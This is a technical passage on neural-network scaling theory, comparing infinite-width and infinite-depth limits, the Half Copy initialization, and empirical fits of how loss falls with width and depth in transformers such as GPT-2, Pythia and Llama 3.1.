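If M is proportional to N, as in most transformers, ρ is proportional to 1/L and goes to zero as the network deepens. The network then loses the diversity between layers. Yang and colleagues thought that blocks with several matrices could keep this diversity only by giving up full learning. In *Sliding Networks*, Zhou and Bordelon (2026) avoid this tradeoff by letting the total number of hidden neurons, ML, grow only in proportion to N, so that ρ stays at a fixed positive value.

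The ML neurons together add a random part of variance proportional to ρ to each coordinate. Let b be an adjustable constant that multiplies every branch. In a ReLU network without normalization, the average squared coordinate grows before training by a factor of

e^(b²ρ/2).

With b = 1, this is 1.003 for the 48-layer shape in the table above, where ρ = 0.005. With ρ = 1 it is 1.65, the same growth as in a ReLU network with α = 1/2.

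The link to α = 1/2 is exact if the entries of each block's second matrix start with variance 1/M. The branch factor is then b√(N/M)/L, which is proportional to 1/L when M is proportional to N. At fixed ρ, however, N/M = ρL, so the factor becomes b√(ρ/L). The blocks still learn at full strength because narrow blocks mean fewer neurons in total, so each neuron can have large outgoing weights without the sum exploding.

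Zhou and Bordelon derive the limit as N and L go to infinity, mostly using methods from physics, without a complete proof. Each residual coordinate follows an SDE through the layers, while the output is deterministic. Under SGD, the coordinates stay jointly Gaussian throughout training, but under Adam they generally do not.

One might instead keep an ordinary shape and strengthen the branches, raising b as ρ falls so that b²ρ stays constant. This preserves the randomness at initialization but changes the training. In a linear network with b = 1, ρ = 1 and an effective learning rate of 1, the average squared coordinate at the last layer goes from 2.7 to 84 in one step. With b = 4 and ρ = 1/16, it also starts at 2.7 but goes to about 820. The learning rate must therefore shrink like 1/b, and as b grows, the features inside the blocks gradually stop changing during training. Simulated networks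 of width 2,048 gave an average of 83 in the first case, close to the predicted 84. At ρ = 2, however, networks of widths 1,024 to 4,096 gave averages between about 2,000 and 2,900, above the predicted 1,645, so the limit can be a poor guide when ρ is large.

### Sliding neurons between width and depth

The limit depends on M and L only through their product. Take two consecutive layers with M neurons each and merge them into one layer with 2M. The neurons of the second layer now read the vector slightly earlier than before, and nothing else changes. Zhou and Bordelon call this regrouping *sliding*. For SGD and Adam, they estimate a network's distance from the limit as

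1/√N + 1/L + 1/√(ML).

The term √ρ no longer appears because the randomness it measured is now part of the limit. For Muon, an optimizer that evens out the strengths of the different directions in each matrix update, the last term is 1/M, so each layer must also be wide.

They tested convergence on CIFAR-10 with networks of width N = q² and M = L = q, which keeps ρ at 1. The predicted error is proportional to 1/q. After one pass through the data, the output error in the larger networks fell as q^(−0.95), close to the prediction. After ten passes, or 7,800 steps, it fell only as q^(−0.23). The theory treats the number of steps as fixed while the network grows, and 7,800 steps is already too many for that assumption to work well at these sizes.

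Regrouping also changed the output scores more after longer training, but the change was smaller when the network already had more layers. With N = ML = 576, splitting 18 layers into 36 changed the scores by 0.25 on average after one pass and by 1.11 after ten. Going from 72 to 144 layers changed them by 0.19 after one pass and by 0.91 after ten.

### Half Copy and the parameter savings

Keeping ρ fixed leads to unusual network shapes. If the parameter count grows by a factor of R³ and the depth by a factor of R, N must grow by R^(3/2) and M by only √R. Zhou and Bordelon used N = 4,048 and M ≈ 810 in a 40-layer transformer with 393 million parameters in its blocks, whereas the conventional shape of the same size had N = 1,280 and M = 2,560.

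Their *Half Copy* initialization keeps the conventional shape and restores the randomness by correlating the starting weights. It divides each layer's neurons into groups. Neurons in a group start with the same incoming weights, and their outgoing weights have a correlation of 1/3. The sum of c such neurons has c · (1 + (c − 1)/3) times the variance of one neuron. For a group of four, this factor is 8, twice that of four independent neurons, which makes up for a halving of ρ. When N, M and L all grow by R, each group needs about 3R neurons. The initialization groups attention heads in the same way.

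Exact copies of a neuron would receive identical updates, which would waste their parameters. Half Copy gives copied neurons different outgoing weights, so their gradients differ from the first step.

Zhou and Bordelon compared four ways of growing a small tuned network: conventional growth, the strong-branch recipe, fixed ρ and Half Copy. Conventional growth multiplies N, M and L by R. The strong-branch recipe uses the same shapes but raises b and lowers the learning rate inside the blocks. The table gives the training loss, averaged over three runs, of transformers after 5,000 Adam steps on Tiny Shakespeare, a small text that they predict character by character.

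| Recipe | 393M, 40 layers | 393M, 4 layers | 815M, 51 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.439 | 0.409 | 0.392 |
| Strong branches | 0.399 | 0.369 | 0.386 |
| Fixed ρ | 0.409 | 0.370 | 0.368 |
| Half Copy | 0.354 | 0.336 | 0.306 |

Half Copy did best at every size shown. Strong branches did better than fixed ρ at 40 layers but worse at 51, as one would expect if the blocks learn less as depth grows.

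From such runs, Zhou and Bordelon estimate that fixed ρ takes 20% fewer parameters than a conventional network to reach the same loss, and Half Copy 40% fewer, with both figures rounded down. On CIFAR-10, a fixed-ρ network with 12.9 million parameters had a lower loss than a conventional one with 19.6 million, a saving of 34%. On Tiny Shakespeare, they had to interpolate between network sizes, and the estimated savings for fixed ρ ranged from 23% to 35% depending on the method and the size. For Half Copy, they could compare networks directly, and found savings of 46% on CIFAR-10 and 52% on Tiny Shakespeare.

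Poor tuning of the conventional networks doesn't seem to explain the gap. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment, Zhou and Bordelon retuned the learning rate at two larger sizes, and Half Copy still came first, fixed ρ second and conventional growth third. Reusing the small network's learning rate raised the loss by at most 0.016 for these three recipes. It raised the loss by up to 0.073 for the strong-branch recipe, because that recipe's best learning rate had changed by a factor of at least eight.

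A more serious limitation is that all these figures are training losses. Tiny Shakespeare has only about a million characters, so each run went through the text about 20 times with hundreds of parameters per character. A lower loss may partly reflect better memorization. The savings show that initial randomness and shape affect how fast a network fits its training data, but they need to be confirmed on text the network hasn't seen.

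### How much GPT-2's layers add

Zhou and Bordelon also measured how the residual vector changes through the layers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, using a 124-million-parameter version they trained themselves. They summed each layer's average squared change and compared the total with the average squared coordinate of the input vector. Before training, the total was 0.081 and the input value was 0.0008, so the random branches contributed about 100 times as much as the input.

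They take this as evidence that a useful limit must keep the random part. But the figure depends heavily on GPT-2's default settings. The input vector is the sum of a token vector and a position vector whose entries start at a size of 0.02, which accounts for the 0.0008. As Hayou notes, GPT-2 also scales its initial branch weights by 1/√L, which corresponds to α = 1/2. Larger starting vectors or α = 1 would give a much smaller ratio. The measurement describes a common practice but doesn't show that it is a good one.

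We can compare the square of the vector's total displacement with the sum of the squares of the steps made at each layer. Over 12 layers, the ratio would be 12 if the vector moved along a straight path in equal steps, and 1 if the steps were unrelated. After 15,000 training steps, it was 1.24 for 12 layers and 1.61 for a version with 24 thinner layers. The path is therefore far from smooth at the scale of single layers, but the steps aren't necessarily random, since different layers can also learn to move the vector in different directions.

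### Same limit, different loss

Sliding leaves both the limit and the parameter count unchanged, so it directly tests whether the limit determines performance. On Tiny Shakespeare, Zhou and Bordelon rebuilt networks with 16 to 40 layers as 4-layer networks, with three runs for each combination of four recipes and five sizes. The shallower network had the lower training loss in all 60 pairs. In a single series of Half Copy runs with 25 million parameters, the loss fell from 0.724 with 16 layers to 0.690 with 4, 0.595 with 2 and 0.426 with 1.

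GPT-2 gave the opposite result. Zhou and Bordelon regrouped its 12 layers into 1, 2 or 4, or split them into 24, and trained each version once on 10 billion tokens.

| Layers | Loss on unseen text | Accuracy on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.615 | 28.1% |
| 2 | 3.236 | 29.3% |
| 4 | 3.135 | 29.4% |
| 12 | 3.076 | 30.9% |
| 24 | 3.063 | 30.6% |

HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible ending for a short passage, and guessing gives 25%. The GPT-2 runs used about one pass through their data, whereas the Tiny Shakespeare runs used many passes. Wide, shallow networks may be better at memorizing a short text, and deep ones better at learning patterns that carry over to new text, but the experiments differ in too many ways to test this. Zhou and Bordelon write that they have neither a theory nor a reliable intuition for when depth should beat width.

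The largest differences don't contradict the theory, because they involve networks with one to four layers, which are far from any infinite-depth limit. When both networks were deep, regrouping mattered less. Going from 12 to 24 layers changed GPT-2's loss by 0.4%. On Tiny Shakespeare, going from 20 to 100 layers at nearly the same size raised the training loss by about 1% for conventional growth and for fixed ρ, and by almost 4% for Half Copy and strong branches.

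## The shape that brings a network closest to its limit

When an error bound has separate terms for width and depth, we can use it to choose a network's shape by fixing the number of parameters and finding the N, M and L that minimize the bound. *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes* does this for residual networks with two-matrix blocks and α = 1, and predicts that width should grow as the square of depth. This prediction, the clearest to come from the joint limits, depends on a theorem, a conjecture and a choice made to suit hardware.

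### Minimizing the error at a fixed size

The L blocks hold 2LMN parameters. Constant factors don't affect how the best shape changes with size, so we can take P = LMN. Then ML = P/N, and the proved bound on the distance from the limit becomes

1/L + √(N/(ML)) + 1/√N = 1/L + N/√P + 1/√N.

A larger N shrinks the last term but enlarges the middle one, because the same parameter count then allows fewer neurons. Up to a constant factor, their sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives N ∝ P^(1/3) and an error proportional to P^(−1/6). The term 1/L doesn't change this rate as long as L grows at least as fast as P^(1/6).

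For the network's output, this bound is too pessimistic. The conjectured output error has N/(ML) as its middle term, without the square root. At fixed P, this term equals N²/P, and setting it equal to 1/√N gives N ∝ P^(2/5) and an error proportional to P^(−1/5).

| | Proved bound | Conjectured output error |
|---|---|---|
| Best N | P^(1/3) | P^(2/5) |
| Best ML | P^(2/3) | P^(3/5) |
| Smallest L that keeps the rate | P^(1/6) | P^(1/5) |
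| Error | P^(−1/6) | P^(−1/5) |
| N at P = 10⁹, all constants set to 1 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Smallest L at P = 10⁹ | 32 | 63 |

Halving the error takes 64 times as many parameters according to the proved bound and 32 times as many according to the conjecture.

### Choosing the depth

Both calculations determine the product ML but not M and L separately. With a billion parameters and N = 4,000, the conjectured formula gives errors of the same order for 63 layers with 4,000 hidden neurons each and for 1,000 layers with 250 each. Chaintron, Chizat and Maass break the tie by taking the smallest depth, which lets the most computation run in parallel. The result is

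L ∝ P^(1/5), M ∝ P^(2/5), N ∝ P^(2/5),

so both widths are proportional to L². Doubling the depth means making N and M four times as large, which multiplies the parameter count by 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 and halves the error. A network with 30 layers and width 3,000 would grow into one with 60 layers and width 12,000. At a fixed aspect ratio, it would have 60 layers and width 6,000, with only eight times the original parameters.

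Designers who already keep M proportional to N don't need the tie-break. Their N/(ML) is proportional to 1/L, so the conjectured error reduces to 1/L + 1/√N, which is smallest when N ∝ L². In the proved bound, the middle term is instead proportional to 1/√L, which outweighs 1/L. Balancing 1/√L against 1/√N gives N ∝ L, the constant aspect ratio that many designers already use. The case for growing width as the square of depth in ordinary transformers therefore depends entirely on whether the middle term should have a square root.

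### How much of this is proved

A shape that minimizes an upper bound on the error also minimizes the error only if the error is as large as the bound. In 15-step experiments, the error in the residual vectors was as large as the proved bound, so a constant aspect ratio is the better choice for making a network's internal activations match the limit. The output error in the same experiments was smaller, and √((0.15·N/(ML))² + (0.9/√N)²) fitted it well.

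Gibson and Reisinger (2026), in *Outputs Converge Faster than Hidden States in Trained Deep ResNets*, have since proved much of the conjecture. For convex losses, Gaussian initial weights and a fixed number of training steps, they show that the output differs from its infinite-depth limit at the same N by at most a constant times

1/L + 1/√(ML) + N/(ML),

with high probability. The additional term 1/√(ML) doesn't affect the optimal shape, because it is no larger than 1/√N whenever ML is at least N.

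The output has a smaller error than the final residual vector because it depends on only a few of the vector's N directions. In any one fixed direction, the random part of the vector's error is only about 1/√(ML), but adding up all N directions multiplies this by √N. The output avoids this factor, but its error still includes the square of the residual vector's error, which gives the N/(ML) term. The proof is difficult because errors from earlier training steps return through other directions, so Gibson and Reisinger had to find a set of directions that is closed under this feedback.

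The measure of distance between outputs depends on the loss. It is the root-mean-square distance for squared error. For the loss used in language models, it compares predicted probabilities, so a difference in the score of a very unlikely token has little effect.

Their theorem requires N to grow no faster than M and no faster than L·M^(2/3), and the shape N ∝ M ∝ L² meets both conditions. But the theorem keeps N fixed, and Gibson and Reisinger only sketch the step to infinite N, which gives the 1/√N term. They also prove only an upper bound on the error, whereas the conjecture states its exact order. If the error is smaller than this bound for some shapes, the optimal shape could change again.

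### The shapes of Llama 3.1

Chaintron, Chizat and Maass say that their rule matches common practice, in which M and N grow in proportion to each other and faster than L. They cite Meta's Llama 3 models as an example. Gibson and Reisinger also say that N ∝ L² is close to the shapes of large models in use. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the dimensions needed to check this.

| | 8B | 70B | 405B |
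|---|---|---|---|
| Depth L | 32 | 80 | 126 |
| Residual width N | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| Feedforward width M | 14,336 | 28,672 | 53,248 |
| N/L | 128 | 102 | 130 |
| N/L² | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The first half of the remark holds, since M/N stays between 3.25 and 3.5, but the second half doesn't hold over the whole range. From the smallest model to the largest, depth grew by a factor of 3.9 and width by a factor of 4.0, almost exactly in proportion. N/L² therefore fell to a quarter of its starting value, whereas under the square rule it would have stayed constant. Scaling up from the 8B model by that rule would have given the largest model about 72 layers and a width of about 20,900.

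From 8B to 70B, depth grew faster than width. From 70B to 405B, width doubled while depth grew by a factor of 1.6. This is closer to the rule, which would have required width to grow by a factor of 2.5. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and engineering also affected the depths. Meta removed one layer each from the first and last groups of processors to balance their workloads, which probably explains why the largest model has 126 layers instead of 128.

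Llama's departure from the rule raises the theory's conjectured error only a little. At a fixed aspect ratio, that error still falls as P^(−1/6), limited by the term 1/√N. Between the 8B and 405B models, this term fell to 50% of its starting value, and with the rule's shape it would have fallen to 44%. The models also meet the main condition for approaching the limit, which is that ML/N grows. In their feedforward blocks it rises from 112 to 280 to 410, according to Chaintron's June 2026 talk, also called *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*.

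It is less clear whether the attention branches are close to a limit where ML/N is infinite. Their ML/N is only 0.25 in the smallest model, which has 32 heads per layer, and 0.98 in the largest, which has 128. These values aren't directly comparable with those for the feedforward blocks, because the theory treats the 128 coordinates inside each head as a constant.

The comparison can test only the exponents, because the theory doesn't predict the aspect ratio at any particular size. With the constants fitted in the 15-step experiments, the best N for a network with the 8B model's value of LMN would be about 8,000, twice that model's actual width. Those constants come from small tanh networks trained on ten random examples, and a different task would give different ones. The constant in front of 1/L was too small to measure in those experiments, so they can't be used to estimate how shallow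 a real network could be before its error increased.

### Closeness and performance

Even if the square rule is right about the error, a network with that shape may not predict better than networks with other shapes. All the shapes in the calculation approach the same limit, so shape affects only how far a finite network deviates from it. That deviation can raise or lower the loss.

Zhou and Bordelon raise the same objection to their own theory. For their limit, in which N/(ML) stays fixed, balancing the three error terms gives M ∝ L ∝ √N. Doubling the depth then requires quadrupling the residual width but only doubling the hidden width, and the error falls as P^(−1/4), faster than the P^(−1/5) of the square rule. But the two rules lead to different infinite networks, and we can't tell from their convergence rates which network is better. Zhou and Bordelon conclude that a smaller approximation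 error does not necessarily mean a lower loss, and their regrouping experiments support this.

Work on the frozen-kernel limit had already shown that bringing a network closer to its limit can make it perform worse. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020) reports that nonlinear convolutional networks consistently outperformed their limiting kernels by large margins. The finite networks often did best at learning rates that would make the linearized infinite network diverge.

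One reply is that limits with feature learning are different, because there finite size mostly does harm. Suppose a finite network's output is f + b + ξ, where f is the limit's output, b is a systematic shift and ξ is a random part that averages to zero over initializations. For a target y, the squared error is on average

(y − f − b)² + variance of ξ.

The random part always raises the loss. The shift can lower it, but not if the limit already fits the target exactly, because the shift then adds b² to the loss. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (2023) studies networks in the mean-field scaling and generally finds that both contributions are larger in narrower networks and make them perform worse. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) finds that wider networks perform better and keep the same qualitative features, although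 their numerical agreement slowly breaks down with longer training. These results are good evidence for adding width when the number of parameters can grow, but they don't settle how to divide a fixed number of parameters between width and depth.

A rough estimate from the formula also suggests that the best shape for the loss may differ from the best shape for the output. Suppose that M is proportional to N, that the error of order 1/√N is entirely random, and that the errors of order 1/L and N/(ML) are systematic. The random error then adds about 1/N to the loss. If the limit fits the data exactly, the systematic errors add about 1/L², and the best shape is again N ∝ L². If the limit doesn't fit exactly, the systematic errors can change the loss by about 1/L, and balancing this against 1/N gives N ∝ L, a constant aspect ratio. Language models belong to the second case, because nobody can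 predict the next token of a text with certainty.

The reply also assumes that the limit describes the training run. According to *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026), the infinite-width limit with a fixed amount of data captures wide convolutional networks on simple tasks such as CIFAR-10 but overestimates performance when there is a lot of data relative to model size. Under the scaling law that Meta fitted for Llama 3, the recommended amount of data for a model with 402 billion parameters was 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 per parameter.

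Closeness to the limit is also useful for hyperparameter transfer, whether or not the limit is the best possible network. In the analysis by Ghosh and colleagues, settings copied from a small network work in a large one because both approach the same limit. A shape that brings both networks close to that limit is therefore useful for transfer, even if another shape has a lower loss.

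## How loss falls with width and with depth

A network's distance from its limit affects the loss only indirectly. Several theories start from the loss itself and give width and depth separate terms:

loss = c_N/N^a + c_L/L^b + (terms that don't depend on shape).

The first term is the loss that remains because the residual vector has only N coordinates, and the second is the loss that remains because the network has only L layers. Adding layers does not reduce the first term, and widening them does not reduce the second.

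At a fixed parameter count, N²L is constant, so making a network 1% wider makes it about 2% shallower. The width term then falls by about a × 1%, and the depth term rises by about 2b × 1%. At the best shape the two changes cancel, which means that

a · c_N/N^a = 2b · c_L/L^b.

N^a is therefore proportional to L^b, and

N ∝ L^(b/a).

As P grows, the best depth grows as P^(a/(a+2b)) and the best width as P^(b/(a+2b)), while the sum of the two terms shrinks as P^(−ab/(a+2b)). The coefficients c_N and c_L affect the aspect ratio at a given size, and the exponents determine whether it changes with size. If a = b, the aspect ratio stays constant. If b = 2a, width should grow as the square of depth, because the depth term soon becomes small and new parameters then reduce the sum more when they are used to add width. If the depth term shrank exponentially with L, the best depth would grow only as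 the logarithm of the width.

### When the data set the exponents

In *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan calculate a and b for a simplified transformer that does *in-context learning*. Each sequence contains example pairs (x, y) and a new x, and the network must predict the missing y without changing its weights. The linear function from x to y differs between sequences, so each sequence is a new regression problem. The network's attention is linear, meaning it weights tokens by raw dot products without a softmax, and its branch factor is 1/L.

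Each layer of such a network can carry out one step of gradient descent on the regression problem, so L layers can carry out L steps. How many steps the network needs depends on the data.

If the coordinates of x are independent and vary equally, depth helps only when sequences are short, and one layer is enough when they are very long. When a sequence has as many examples as x has coordinates, one layer leaves half of the initial loss and infinitely many layers leave none, according to the paper's loss formula. With c examples per coordinate, one layer leaves 1/(1 + c) of the initial loss. The paper's text gives the square of this fraction, which contradicts its formula.

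One layer is also enough for long sequences when x varies more in some directions than in others, provided these directions are the same in every sequence. Training can then store the right step size for each direction in the weights. However, if the variance in some direction is later s times what it was in training, each layer multiplies the error in that direction by 1 − s. At s = 3, the error doubles in size with every layer, so a deep network does much worse than a shallow one.

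Depth becomes necessary when the directions rotate at random from one sequence to the next. The network can no longer store a step size for each direction and learns a single one for all of them. The direction with the largest variance, λ_1, limits this step, because too large a step would make the error there grow. With a step of 1/λ_1, L layers multiply the error in direction k by

(1 − λ_k/λ_1)^L ≈ e^(−Lλ_k/λ_1).

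A direction with a hundredth of the largest variance therefore needs about 100 layers.

Suppose that λ_k is proportional to k^(−r), and that the directions after the k-th together account for a loss proportional to k^(−s). A network with L layers learns the directions whose variance is at least about 1/L of the largest. These are the first L^(1/r) directions, and the rest leave a loss proportional to L^(−s/r). A network of width N sees x only through N fixed combinations of its coordinates, so it can learn about N directions, which leaves a loss proportional to N^(−s). In this model a = s and b = s/r, and the best shape is

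L ∝ N^r.

For r = 1, the aspect ratio is constant. For r = 2, the hundredth direction has 1/10,000 of the first one's variance, so a network wide enough to represent 100 directions needs about 10,000 layers to learn them. Depth should then grow as the square of width, whereas minimizing the distance to the limit would have width grow as the square of depth.

The depth exponent is fairly robust within the model. It stays the same when every layer has its own weights, provided those weights start out equal. It also stays the same when the attention matrices train separately, although the loss then falls at a different rate with training time. In experiments with softmax attention and Adam, more layers also lowered the loss.

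These results come from an infinite limit in which the number of coordinates in x, the sequence length and the width grow in fixed proportions while depth stays finite. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan derive each power law by limiting one resource and leaving all the others unlimited. But the best combination of width and depth depends on the loss when both are limited, and adding the width and depth terms only approximates that loss.

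### Why width might contribute 1/N

A language model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, and even more concepts, in a vector of at most a few thousand numbers. It can do this if the directions it assigns to different features overlap, which researchers call *superposition*. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that these overlaps produce a loss proportional to 1/N.

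The toy model compresses a list of n features, most of which are inactive at any time, to N numbers and is trained to reconstruct the list from them. It has no transformer layers. Changing how training shrinks or enlarges the weights can make the model represent either a few features cleanly or all of them with overlaps.

In the idealized case, the model represents roughly the N most frequent features and ignores the rest, so its loss is proportional to their total frequency. If the i-th feature's frequency is proportional to i^(−f), with f above 1, the loss falls as N^(−(f−1)). The width exponent then depends on the data, as it does in the regression model.

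With strong superposition, an active feature leaks into the reconstruction of every other feature by an amount equal to the dot product of their vectors. The squared error is the square of that, and for random unit vectors in N dimensions the squared dot product averages 1/N. Arranging the vectors more cleverly doesn't help much. Among n unit vectors, the largest squared dot product is at least

(n − N)/(N(n − 1)),

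which is close to 1/N when n is much larger than N. In experiments with 1,000 features and widths from 10 to 100, the exponent stayed near 1 for a wide range of f. When frequencies fell very steeply it rose to about 2(f − 1), which exceeds 1 once f is above 1.5. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, puts the measured exponent for token frequencies near 1, well inside the range where the 1/N law should hold.

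Liu and colleagues also fitted the losses of open language models and found a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. According to the review, their supporting measurements concern the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores, so they don't identify what causes the loss to fall in the rest of the network. Random errors of order 1/√N in a finite network's output also add about 1/N to the loss, so they could produce the same exponent by a different mechanism. The superposition argument is about packing vectors into a finite space and doesn't use infinite networks.

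### Why depth might contribute 1/L

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a network could use its layers. Each layer could build more abstract features from the previous layer's output. The layers could be small steps along a smooth path, as in the ODE limit. Or they could all attempt roughly the same transformation, each with its own error, so that adding their outputs averages the errors out.

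Averaging across layers makes the loss fall as 1/L. If each of the L layers contributes 1/L of its estimate and the errors are independent, the combined error scales as √L · (1/L) = 1/√L. Near its minimum, the loss is proportional to the square of this error, and therefore to 1/L.

A smooth path gives a different exponent. Replacing a curved path with a straight step of length 1/L causes an error of order 1/L². If L such errors have random signs, they add up to √L/L² = L^(−3/2), and the loss falls as 1/L³. If they all have the same sign, they add up to 1/L, and the loss falls as 1/L².

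To see which description fits language models, Liu and colleagues ran the open Pythia models on two million tokens of web text and measured how far each layer turned the residual vector. In the 24-layer model with 410 million parameters, the first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees, and most layers in between by roughly 25. About 99.6% of tokens followed this pattern. For the remaining 0.4%, mostly the first tokens of documents, the vector stopped turning early. If layers built up levels of abstraction, we would expect the vector to stop turning early for many simple tokens.

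Across Pythia models of different depths, the average angle in the middle layers was roughly proportional to 1/L. Deeper models therefore divide the same work into smaller steps instead of adding new stages at the end. Consecutive changes to the vector pointed in nearly unrelated directions, which is evidence against a smooth path. The two findings are compatible if each layer's own error is larger than the part it shares with the other layers. The errors then dominate any comparison between neighboring layers, while the shared parts add up over the whole network. Results were broadly similar in the Qwen-2.5 and OPT model families, although the pattern was less clear in OPT.

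The team then trained "student" networks with 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer "teacher" of the same width, 32. When each teacher layer had its own random weights, the vector followed a jagged path through the teacher, and the students' loss fell as their depth increased, with an exponent close to 1. When all the teacher's layers shared the same weights, the path was smooth, and the exponent depended on how far training had progressed. For a teacher whose predictions were spread over many outputs, the exponent was near 1 early in training and approached 3 later. For a teacher that put nearly all its probability on a few outputs, the exponent was still near 1 at the end, because the students learned so slowly that their loss was still falling.

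That last result weakens the case for averaging. Language models also learn sharply peaked predictions, and their training usually stops while the loss is still falling, so an exponent near 1 could also come from a model that hasn't finished learning a smooth path. The better evidence for averaging is that consecutive changes point in unrelated directions. Students trained on the teacher with independent layers showed the same pattern as Pythia, including updates of even size, proportional to 1/L.

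Averaging can happen within separate groups of layers rather than across the whole network. In a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, Liu and colleagues disrupted the tokens "The Space Needle" in a sentence that should continue with "Seattle", then restored single vectors to see which ones recovered the answer. Two separate groups of layers mattered. An early group appears to retrieve information about the landmark, and a later one extracts the city. If a model has a fixed number of such groups, adding layers makes each group larger, and the loss can still fall as 1/L.

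### The regression model with softmax attention

In the linear-attention model, the depth exponent depends on how quickly the variances of x fall off, whereas under the averaging argument it is 1 for any data. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares linear and softmax attention on the same kind of regression data.

For the original task with very long sequences, linear attention again gave exponents that varied with the data, whereas a single softmax layer solved the task completely. Softmax can put nearly all its weight on the one example that matches the new x and copy its label. Linear attention can't ignore the other examples, so it has to learn the strong directions before the weak ones.

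In a harder task, the model had to predict the average label of the two examples most similar to the new x. Linear attention stopped improving after one or two layers. With softmax attention, the loss approached a floor as depth L increased, and the excess loss above that floor fell roughly as 1/L for every data distribution tested.

In this network, each layer makes its own prediction from the same examples, and the output is the average. Let A be the mean squared error of a single layer's prediction and C the mean product of the errors of two different layers. The square of an average over L layers contains L² products, of which L pair a layer with itself, so the loss is exactly

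C + (A − C)/L.

With A = 1 and C = 0.2, the loss is 0.28 for 10 layers and 0.208 for 100. It doesn't fall below C because a smooth softmax can't reliably put weights of exactly one half on two examples and zero on the rest, and all layers share this error.

The experiments show that A and C settle to constants as depth grows. The averaging comes partly from the design, which keeps the example tokens fixed so that later layers can't build on the results of earlier ones. Peng and colleagues report signs of the same behavior after relaxing several of the design's simplifications. Their results give good reason not to apply linear attention's exponents to real transformers, but they don't show that language models must have b = 1.

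### Fitting both exponents to language models

Liu and colleagues estimated a and b from reconstructed losses of the models that DeepMind trained for its 2022 Chinchilla study. They added a third term for the number of training tokens and a constant for the loss that no model can avoid. After they excluded the 40 runs with the highest losses, most of them at an early stage of training, 203 runs remained. The fit gave

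a = 0.98 ± 0.08 and b = 1.2 ± 0.3,

with an exponent of 0.30 ± 0.01 for data and an average error of 0.4% in the loss. Replacing L with L − 2, because the first and last layers behave differently, changed b to 1.1 ± 0.2.

The depth exponent is less certain because the Chinchilla models vary little in shape. In that family, L grows roughly as N^0.67, so a depth term proportional to L^(−1.2) falls as N^(−0.8), at almost the same rate as the width term. The team refitted the formula to 200 random resamples of the runs and obtained b = 1.01 ± 0.02. The ±0.02 can't be a realistic margin, because it is 15 times narrower than the standard error and resampled fits should scatter around the original estimate of 1.2.

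Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and assume that a and b are exactly 1 for all current language models. In their view, changes to the data or architecture affect only the coefficients. The best aspect ratio is then constant,

N/L = c_N/(2c_L),

and the width term is twice the depth term. When a model also has the best number of training tokens for its compute, data, width and depth account for the avoidable loss in the proportions 3:2:1.

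Their fit to 235 Chinchilla runs gave c_N = 381 and c_L = 2.98, and therefore a best ratio of 64 ± 6. Applied to networks with 1.47 billion parameters, the formula gives these values:

| Shape | N/L | Width term | Depth term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 23, N = 2,305 | 100 | 0.165 | 0.130 | 0.295 |
| L = 31, N = 1,987 | 64 | 0.192 | 0.096 | 0.288 |
| L = 48, N = 1,600 | 33 | 0.238 | 0.062 | 0.300 |
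| L = 207, N = 768 | 3.7 | 0.496 | 0.014 | 0.510 |

Loss changes little near the optimal ratio. A ratio of 100 raises it by only 0.007 compared with 64, whereas the 207-layer network has a much higher loss because its vectors are narrow. Liu and Gore report that any ratio from about 20 to 180 raises the avoidable loss by less than 5%. Their formula gives nearly 7% at those two ends and reaches 5% at about 24 and 157, but by either account shape matters little within this range.

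Six Pythia models gave a lower best ratio of width to depth, 37 ± 7. A third family, Farseer, can't provide another estimate because its designers kept width N exactly proportional to depth L, so the width and depth terms in the loss can't be told apart.

Farseer and Chinchilla support the predicted overall decline of the avoidable loss as P^(−1/3). This is much steeper than Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076, partly because their formula has no constant for the unavoidable loss. But the overall exponent is little help in determining how width should scale with depth. The formula ab/(a + 2b) gives 1/3 for a = b = 1 and also for a = 0.8 and b = 2, and in the second case width should grow as L^2.5.

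### What the uncertainty in b leaves open

Suppose the best ratio is 64 at a billion parameters and a = 0.98. The next table shows how best to grow the network to a trillion parameters for values of b within two standard errors of 1.2.

| b | Depth grows by | Width grows by | N/L at a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 22 | 6.7 | 19 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 9.4 | 52 |
| 1.2 | 7.4 | 12 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 14 | 158 |
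| 1.8 | 4.4 | 15 | 220 |

Within one standard error, the best aspect ratio can fall slightly or more than double. The square rule, N ∝ L², would need b = 1.96, about 2.5 standard errors above the estimate. When Liu and Gore let the exponents vary in their fit, they found a = 0.87 ± 0.06 and b = 0.97 ± 0.20, which puts the square rule almost four standard errors away. If the assumed form of the loss is right, the Chinchilla runs support an aspect ratio closer to constant than to the square rule, but they can't establish that it is exactly constant.

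Fits to other sets of models differ by far more than these margins. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) finds that the best width grows only as about L^0.6 in models of up to 50 million parameters, while *The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026) finds that it grows as about L^2.8 in models of up to 7 billion.

### Depth that grows as the logarithm of width

Older theory concerns which functions a network can compute, regardless of whether training finds them. *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (Levine, Wies and colleagues, 2020) measures how well a network can relate two halves of its input. It writes the network's output as a sum of products, each with one factor that depends only on the first half and another that depends only on the second. The smallest number of products needed is the function's *separation rank*. A function of rank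 1 is a single product and can't capture whether the two halves are consistent with each other. A function with a higher rank can model more complicated dependencies between them.

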